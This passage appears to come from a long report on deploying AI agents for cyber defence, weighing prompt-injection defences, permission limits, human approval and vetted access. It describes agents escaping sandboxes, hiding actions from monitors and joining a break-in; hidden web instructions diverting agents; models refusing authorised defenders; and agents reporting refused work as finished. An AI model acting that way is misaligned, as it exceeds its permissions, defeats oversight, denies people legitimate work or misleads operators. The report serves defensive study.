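| o3-mini | FIDES | 64.3% | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 69.8% | 59.1% | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Basic-IFC | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With o3-mini, FIDES completes about twice as many tasks as Basic when both agents work alone, and slightly more when both have unlimited approvals. The older comparison would misleadingly suggest that the defence lowers completion by 12 percentage points, because it compares FIDES working alone (50.1%) with Basic given unlimited approvals (62.5%). Basic and Basic-IFC have identical completion rates, so completion rates alone would show no benefit from information-flow control, even though it removed a third of the approvals.

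The defence reduces task completion with some models. On GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, FIDES cut approvals from 59.4 to 7.8 but also cut completion from 72.2% to 56.3%. Some of the drop in approvals is an artefact, because the count leaves out tasks the agent failed, so giving up on difficult tasks can lower it.

Prudentia also takes longer and costs more. With o4-mini, it averaged 7.9 turns per banking task, compared with 2.6 for Basic-IFC. With GPT-4o, a travel task cost about 6 cents instead of 1. A hospital could easily afford that, but the extra turns matter more when ransomware is spreading.

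The researchers also ran WASP, a test in which agents use simulated websites containing hidden instructions. The attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. None succeeded against Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the only legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires the agent to act on what other users have written. Such tasks are about the easiest case for the defence, while alert investigation is close to the hardest.

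The guarantee holds only if the labels and policies are right and the user, planner and tools are trustworthy. It doesn't cover a model that misunderstands its task or invents evidence. The researchers counted attacks on AgentDojo as failures partly because they assumed that a person would reject any harmful action. How well people do this under a heavy workload is a separate problem.

### The rising cost of extra protection

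Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) measured a different trade-off in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward, to train software agents to defend a simulated network of 16 machines. A perfect score was zero, and the agent lost points when an attacker took over machines or disrupted services. It also lost points when it restored a machine, because restoring interrupts the service.

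The researchers deliberately left the login, database and front-end servers out of the reward, although the network's operators might care about them. After training, the agent ignored these servers. The researchers then added a separate set of rules that favoured protecting them and blended it with the agent's own choices. At a weight of 0 the agent followed its training, at 1 it followed only the new rules, and at 0.5 both had equal influence.

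The results below are for a defence that prioritises confidentiality, which favours the login and database servers, against an attacker who targets all three servers. "Resilience loss" is the researchers' measure of damage to the servers.

| Defender | Steps that served the priority | Reward | Resilience loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only, no defence | 0% | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Weight 0 | 0% | −588 | 0.61 |
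| Weight 0.5 | 53% | −991 | 0.29 |
| Weight 1 | 100% | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive weight | 52% | −970 | 0.28 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 lowers the reward by about 400 points and halves the resilience loss, but going from 0.5 to 1 takes away more than 2,600 further points and barely reduces the resilience loss. The curve of lost reward is therefore convex, meaning it gets steeper as the weight rises. At a weight of 1, the agent earns a lower reward than a defender that only watches, probably because it spends every step on the favoured servers and none on the rest of the network.

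The curve kept this general shape on simulated networks of up to 61 machines. The best stopping point is less certain. The researchers put the "knee", beyond which the cost climbs sharply, at a weight of 0.75 to 0.79 against an attacker who targets the three servers and 0.65 to 0.77 against one who doesn't. Their text contradicts these numbers by describing the knee as higher against the attacker who doesn't target the servers.

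The adaptive defender switches to the new rules only after it sees an attack on one of the protected servers. Against the attacker in the table, it did only slightly better than a fixed weight of 0.5. Its advantage was larger against an attacker who left those servers alone. It scored −731 in that case, compared with −804 for the fixed weight and −729 for the unmodified agent. But it always reacts late, because the server has already been damaged when the rules change.

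Mujtaba and colleagues also tried training the priority into the agent. This often worked better than blending on the small network, but it failed on larger ones. With 46 machines, an agent trained to protect availability served that priority in only 6% of its steps, down from 89% with 16 machines. The blended agents kept to the priority at every size, which gives some support for setting limits outside the trained model.

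The study doesn't show what happens when an organisation removes permissions, because the agents kept all their tools. The disruption from removing permissions may well follow a similar curve, starting near zero while the hospital removes ones the agent never uses and rising once it reaches ones the agent needs. The hospital could check this by replaying old alerts in an isolated copy of its network, taking away one permission at a time, and recording the number of completed investigations, the number of approvals and the time taken in minutes. It should also include some rehearsed emergencies, because otherwise the credential for restoring backups will look useless.

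### Incidents in which agents had too much access

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The models had open internet access and no safeguards.

The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that isolation can fail between agents as well as between agents and outside systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

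In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then assigned teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it found no easy route that would also have hidden the agents from its monitoring.

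METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a flaw in that monitoring that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

These cases are good evidence that capable models sometimes go beyond their task when they have the means, and that one barrier may not stop them, but they are a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would do so. The institute's models and those behind the July break-in ran without safeguards that commercial products normally have, and the July test was meant to draw out the models' full hacking ability. A hospital's agent would have a narrower task and a more restricted network.

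The gap between testing and use may be smaller for some defenders, though, because security teams sometimes need models with fewer built-in refusals. Those models are closer to the test conditions and make outside controls more important. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since July. The problem therefore went beyond one break-in, but the number of organisations told doesn't indicate how serious the other cases were.

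### The cost of OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's response to the July break-in shows that broad restrictions can delay work. The company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later opened a more limited route for running code and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. A significant number of workloads were still waiting in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI gave priority to moving safety research into the secured environments, which suggests that the restrictions had delayed some of that work too.

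OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or they must pause the activity. Even if these targets are met, an agent that had crossed a critical boundary could continue for an hour. The average criminal intruder in CrowdStrike's cases needed about half that time to reach a second machine, so monitoring at this speed can't replace limits on what the agent can reach.

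The September incident led to a wider pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had stopped all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, having replaced the ban on nearly all tool use with a narrower block on internet access.

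OpenAI could delay its research for 11 days, but a hospital can't stop investigating alerts for that long. If its agent misbehaves, the hospital needs a way to restrict it without switching it off. The joint guidance recommends rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. The hospital could stop the agent from isolating machines and closing alerts but let it keep searching logs, as long as enough analysts are on duty to take over those decisions.

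## Requiring human approval

The hospital's agent must ask a person before it locks a doctor's account or isolates a server that runs patient devices. How much this protects patients depends on how well that person can check the request.

Suppose the agent asks the night analyst to isolate the server that supports the infusion pumps on three wards. To check the request properly, she needs time, which she won't have if forty other requests are waiting. She also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the server's own logs, because an agent that has misread an alert may still write a convincing summary. She has to know enough to tell ransomware from a backup job that rewrites thousands of files, and she needs the authority to refuse without waking a manager. She should not be penalised if a reasonable refusal turns out to be wrong, because if her manager questions only her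 refusals, she will soon approve everything.

### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, distinguishes "in-the-loop" control, where the agent can't act until a person approves each action, from "on-the-loop" control, where the agent acts unless the person monitoring it intervenes. Reviewing actions afterwards can't prevent a mistake, but staff can still undo it and correct the agent's settings.

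Requiring approval differs from monitoring mainly in what happens when the person is asleep or distracted. An agent that needs approval to isolate a computer has to wait while ransomware spreads, whereas an agent that is only monitored can isolate the wrong computer before anyone notices. Monitoring also works only when the person has time to step in. Isolating one laptop takes seconds, so nobody can realistically stop it halfway, but an analyst could stop an agent that is isolating a whole department's computers one after another.

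*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews with developers that identified another kind of oversight, in which the person and the agent plan the work together before it starts. Joint planning may be the only practical option for the military cyber agent, because its commander can't sensibly approve hundreds of separate probes but could approve a route, a method and a list of systems to leave alone.

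### The approver's workload

If the hospital's agent sends 600 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes 20 staff hours, or two and a half eight-hour shifts without a break. If the hospital removes 80% of the requests, the remaining 120 take four hours to check.

The time that requests spend waiting falls even more steeply. Suppose one approver is always on duty and requests arrive at random. If each check takes s minutes and the approver is busy for a share u of the time, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a check begins:

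s · u / (2 · (1 − u))

At 600 requests a day, the approver is busy 83% of the time and the average wait is five minutes. At 120 requests a day, the average wait is about 12 seconds. Real requests come in bursts because one intrusion can set off many alerts. The longest waits would therefore come during an attack.

The hospital can reduce approval requests by removing permissions the agent doesn't need, letting it take easily reversed actions without approval, and combining related requests, such as those for five laptops in one incident, into a single decision. It can also use information-flow control, which reduced approvals in tests by Kolluri and colleagues. But they assumed that people would approve every request, so their count measures how often the agent interrupts someone, not how well that person checks the requests.

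### Approval fatigue

Some of the most detailed data on how people respond to agents' requests come from software development. In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

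A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect approver will allow 97% of them. A better test of carelessness is to plant a harmful request and see whether anyone refuses it.

Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that checks commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

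Anthropic sells the product that includes this classifier. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, and an analyst protecting her own hospital would probably do better. Still, six in seven testers let through a clearly dangerous command, which is a poor result even with little at stake.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of that gap may reflect users' preferences rather than safety concerns, since a user can reject a safe plan for solving the wrong problem. But plans also give people more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

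*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. A few involved both problems. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The hospital's equivalent would be a request to isolate "host 10.4.2.17" that doesn't mention the infusion pumps. These reports can't show how often approval fails, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

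Users who switch off approval requests may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent's work.

Fewer requests can make the hospital safer if the approver checks the remaining ones more carefully. The risk is that some harmful requests will be among those that no longer reach a person. Let a be the approver's catch rate with the full workload, b the catch rate with the smaller one, and r the share of harmful requests that still reach the approver. The approver then catches more harmful requests overall if:

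**r · b > a**

With Anthropic's figures of 5% for a and 17% for b, r must be above 29%. A filter that removes 80% of requests at random would send the approver only 20% of the harmful ones and leave the hospital worse off. A filter that sends even half of the harmful requests to the approver would be an improvement.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem the machine didn't flag. Most of the experiments below measure only how people respond to advice.

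Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and how well tested its source was said to be.

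Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an approver more trusting. But these figures include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

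For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

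Those percentages understate the problem because the totals appear to include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, AI background, skill at the task and other differences. Military training may explain the gap, but the researchers couldn't assign people to West Point at random, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier. A 12-minute survey also can't reproduce the pressure of combat or a long night shift.

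Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. If analysts did the same, approval would be much more dangerous than the decision rule suggests, because the rule assumes that nobody refuses a real alert. However, the figure is probably too high. They say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials nearly match the number expected if they had counted every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%, or about 519). If they did, they counted cadets who already agreed with the correct advice as having rejected it.

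Small changes in effort also affect how well people check. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. The hospital should therefore make refusing as easy as approving. If it requires a written explanation for refusals, it should require one for approvals too.

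Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than these studies suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task, while all four without such evidence tested experts on tasks that suited their work. There is little direct evidence about security analysts, though. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how an AI's confidence signals affect analysts' decisions.

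### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile system can either require an operator's approval to fire or fire automatically while an operator monitors it and can stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*.

The Army had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from a system built to stop nuclear missiles, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports nine missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days of combat, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. Even if the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so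 nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

The crews were poorly prepared to notice such errors. A Pentagon advisory board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, according to MIT Technology Review. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) adds that the Army cut training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War and relied on rote drills. He argues that a badly trained crew effectively makes a system fully automatic, even with a person at the controls.

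After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added something close to an approval step. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone made them ready. When radar interference later created a false missile track, the officer coordinating the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, one of them fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker locked onto the F-18 instead.

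An approver has to know what an action will do before approving it, and that officer had either forgotten or never known what the order would do. The hospital's analyst could make the same mistake if a button labelled "prepare isolation" cut off the server as soon as it was pressed.

The Air Force responded by requiring its own authorisation for every Patriot launch. The Army had given its operators too little control, but Hawley says the new rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because the missile attacks it was meant to stop often leave too little time to request it.

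Hawley had long opposed routine use of the automatic mode, so he isn't a neutral witness. But he had set out his concerns in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootdowns, so they weren't hindsight. The Army later taught crews to question the system's identifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### The dispute over approval

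Supporters of human approval argue that it makes someone responsible for a decision and can stop a rare disaster. If the agent cuts off the infusion pumps, patients and regulators can ask a named person why. The approver may also have information the agent lacks, such as that surgeons are using the server.

Critics argue that approval easily becomes a formality that slows the response and shifts blame onto whoever gave it. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, takes Anthropic's 93% approval rate as a sign that human review isn't working as a meaningful control.

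The Patriot case supports the critics' argument about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status, because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. An approver can fairly be held responsible only if they had a realistic chance to refuse. Otherwise, the people who chose the settings and the training should answer for the result.

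The evidence on how approval affects speed is mixed. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026) reports on security engineers at the lender Exeter Finance and at Tyson Foods who limited their AI assistants to reading and drafting, and required a person to approve every response. The engineers still reported detecting threats 36% faster and responding 22% faster. Approval therefore doesn't cancel all the time an AI saves, but the figures are self-reported and don't show how fast an agent would have been with permission to act alone.

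The argument about rare disasters depends on what the approver catches that automated checks miss. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. Using both testers and classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, which hardly justifies hundreds of interruptions.

Human reviewers look more useful in real cases. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 actions by its agent that went beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as permitted by the user. Employees had caught and refused at least some of the 52 actions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

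Critics are right to object to requiring human approval for hundreds of routine commands, but there is a good case for requiring it for a few decisions with serious consequences.

### Testing and improving the approver

The hospital can start by showing the approver the evidence before the agent's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on an AI's wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. The AI's explanations could make over-reliance worse, unless checking its answer was easier than doing the task unaided. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered before seeing any advice, so approvers who see the recommendation first may make more mistakes than those participants did.

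For the pump server, the analyst could review recent logins and file changes and say whether she would isolate the machine before seeing the agent's recommendation. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for serious decisions.

The agent may still influence the analyst by choosing which evidence she sees. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a security centre where an AI assistant gathered evidence and drafted reports while analysts made the final decision. This saves analysts from searching several systems, but an intruder's text file might manipulate the assistant into leaving out a crucial log entry. The analyst needs a direct link to records that the agent can't edit.

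Next, the hospital should plant requests that it knows are wrong and count how many the approver refuses. Approving a planted request must not trigger the action. Staff should know that the tests exist, but not when, and managers shouldn't punish individuals for failing them, or people will refuse real requests to protect themselves. The hospital also needs to replay genuine attacks, because an approver who refuses everything would score perfectly on planted errors.

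Measuring the catch rate reliably takes time because it requires many planted errors. If the hospital plants 40 errors over three months and the approver catches 20, the catch rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 65%. With only ten planted errors, the interval would run from roughly 20% to 80%. Under the decision rule's earlier assumptions, requiring approval for the $2 million server is worthwhile at any catch rate from 35% to 65%, but not at the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved.

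Rotating reviewers could also help. At 600 requests a day, a single approver reaches 50 requests in two hours, and Anthropic's testers were missing about 95% of dangerous commands by their 50th request. At 120 a day, an approver sees only 40 in an eight-hour shift. Anthropic didn't test rotation, and its testers may have tired for other reasons, so the hospital should compare catch rates early and late in a shift before settling on a schedule. It should rotate people within a shift rather than out of the job, because Hawley found that Patriot crews moved on before they had become properly proficient.

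## Model refusals and vetted access for cyber defenders

Even if the hospital gives its agent the right tools and a careful approver, the model may refuse to do the work. For example, an analyst may tell the agent to examine the suspicious program on the ward's workstation, only for it to reply that it can't help with malware. The company that supplies the model, rather than the hospital, set this limit.

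Suppliers restrict cyber work because attack and defence use the same skills. A defender who wants to know whether an intruder could exploit a flaw often has to write a program that exploits it, and an intruder could use the same program. Someone who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart may want to remove it or to copy its method, and the wording rarely shows which.

### How developers restrict cyber work

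Developers train models to refuse requests that look harmful. Most also add classifiers that screen requests and can block them or pass them to a weaker model. For example, when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Developers then offer vetted access, giving a model's restricted cyber functions only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

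A model keeps its trained refusals when its classifiers are removed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete requests for exploits, ways around logins and other advanced techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of these requests with its classifiers on and 2.0% for vetted users without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. A buyer who negotiates only the removal of classifiers could therefore gain very little, at least for this kind of work.

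### Defensive refusal bias

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models refuse people who are plainly defenders. The researchers, from Scale AI, used 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request came from someone authorised to defend those systems, so every refusal was a mistake.

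The study tested three models from 2024 and searched their answers for typical refusal phrases. The refusal count includes outright refusals, advice to consult a professional, and answers too general to use.

| Group of requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
| With attack terms such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
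| Without attack terms | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The figure for system hardening is the strangest, because hardening is among the most purely defensive kinds of security work. It means closing off ways into a computer, for instance by switching off unused services.

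Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without attack terms as semantically equivalent, but the two groups don't look like matched pairs. The percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack term, so the comparison group is nearly everything else the students asked. The refusal rates for individual tasks may also rest on few requests. Task type alone predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, which would be surprising if students had often requested the tasks with the highest refusal rates.

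The models were reacting to more than forbidden words. A classifier that used only the attack terms and authorisation statements predicted refusals little better than chance, while one that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning did much better. Avoiding the word "payload" may not help much if the request still resembles an attack.

Students who stated their authorisation, for example by saying they were on the "blue team" (the defenders), met more refusals than those who didn't. When the researchers removed these statements and kept the tasks the same, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with misuse because attackers often make them falsely. Some of the difference between students may also arise because people mention permission mostly when they ask for something risky. The most striking result, a 50% refusal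 rate for requests with both an attack term and a statement of authorisation, seems to come from only about ten requests.

A model has some reason to ignore a user's claim to be authorised, since anyone can type it. Treating the claim as a warning sign is harder to justify, because honest defenders make it too. Vetted access avoids the problem by checking authorisation before the conversation starts.

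### Why a refusal is worse for an agent

A student who gets a refusal can reword the question or do the job by hand, but an unattended agent may be able to do neither. Suppose the hospital's agent searches the logs, analyses the malware and then hardens the workstation. If the model refused each step at the study's rate for that task, independently of the others, the agent would get through all three without a refusal only 37% of the time (1.00 × 0.657 × 0.562).

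Developers can program an agent to rephrase or retry a refused request, so Campbell and colleagues go too far when they write that agents can't. They didn't test agents, but they also suggest, more worryingly, that an agent may fail silently, reporting the job as finished when the model refused part of it. This is worse than an explicit refusal because an analyst who reads "hardening complete" moves on to the next alert while the workstation is still exposed. Developers also commonly begin an agent's instructions by saying it is an authorised security agent, and in this study such statements made refusals more likely.

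Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study on later models, but refusals didn't end with the 2024 models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were encountering high refusal rates across the leading models. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Anthropic figures reported by Help Net Security. Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust, which would mean most of the blocks it removed were false alarms.

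### Anthropic's Fable, Mythos and access tiers

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions. Fable is generally available and has strict cyber safeguards, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is mainly for vetted users. The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out in June 2026. That month, a US government order against them raised questions about export controls.

The hospital could use Fable to review code, patch known flaws and triage alerts. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) says the safeguards on Fable and Anthropic's other general models "block most cyber work" beyond that. The agent could therefore read the logs on the night of the attack but then be blocked from analysing the malware.

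On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged two earlier schemes into a programme with three tiers. The table compares these tiers with the two in OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What the company checks | What it still blocks or forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Identity or business registration, the planned work, login security | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts) and exploit development |
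| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations whose testers do offensive work, up to 75 users | Also evidence of expertise, background checks, control of devices and outbound traffic | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government | Activities banned in every tier |
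| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Identity, the planned work, a hardware security key for individuals | Most exploit development, and usually Astra's restricted cyber functions |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved organisations only | Stronger verification and access controls | Work on systems without permission, and some requests that safeguards still catch |

The hospital needs Defense Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives a target of two days for a decision on Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, where high demand is causing longer waits. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer accept API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, so a hospital agent that still depends on one could lose its access.

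Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, and by default people may review what its automated checks flag. This is a drawback for hospitals, because logs and file names can contain patient details. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. If a hospital outsources its security operations centre, the contractor needs separate approval to use its access on a customer's systems.

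Anthropic tested the tiers with Opus 5.5, another of its models, on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt for a user without vetted access. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives nearly the same rate, 67.6%, for the model with no safeguards.

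The tiers therefore differ sharply in how they treat users' requests for what seems to be mostly offensive work. The test doesn't show how often Defense Access would block a hospital from analysing malware, even though that tier permits it. Anthropic warns that members may still get refusals for work it has approved.

Military users have a harder time getting access. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that it takes a "more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also bans denial-of-service attacks in every tier, and the military cyber agent's order to shut down a radar relay for two hours looks very much like one. The agent's commander would need a separate agreement or another model. Refusals are also part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

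### OpenAI's Daybreak and the limits on Astra

OpenAI recommends the Daybreak Blue tier for most security teams. It covers malware analysis, incident response and similar work, and reduces refusals on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cyber work. Customers approved for either tier have to arrange separately for OpenAI to keep none of their data. OpenAI monitors vetted users.

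OpenAI is stricter about its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed the model's release in August after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. A hospital with only Blue approval gets Astra with the same cyber safeguards as any other customer, so it has to choose between Astra and another model with fewer restrictions. Red approval reduces Astra's refusals.

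These rules have changed within weeks. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page limited reduced refusals on Astra to Red customers. The current version also allows them for Blue users whose organisation has Red approval, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red access for the request itself. On 5 November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber for Red customers who obtain a further approval. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that this model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

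Access also has to be turned on after approval. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for the right users or projects, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user then has to turn on a setting that is off by default. Anthropic's business customers have to assign access to particular roles or workspaces. A hospital could pass every check and still get refusals during an attack months later because nobody finished the setup.

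### Whether restrictions mainly slow defenders

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, makes a strong case against the restrictions. An attacker needs only one capable model that will comply. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, often refuse few requests, and users can remove the remaining refusals. Defenders who rely on commercial models face refusals, applications for access and sudden policy changes that attackers never do. Once open-weight models are good enough, restrictions on commercial models mostly slow users who follow the rules.

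Talos says that after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the commercial model the company normally used refused to help investigate, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Hugging Face could switch at short notice because hosting such models is its business, but a hospital probably couldn't. Cisco, which owns Talos, has a commercial interest here because it sells security products and the data-centre equipment that companies need to run their own models, but that interest doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

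Defenders of the restrictions reply that a delay is valuable while the strongest models are still closed. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says that Project Glasswing, the company's early-access scheme for organisations that secure critical software, gave those organisations a "window of time" to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, a figure that comes from Anthropic and is based on a survey of some of them. The flaws still have to be fixed once they are found, though, and Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

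Both arguments depend on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and on longer attacks on simulated networks.

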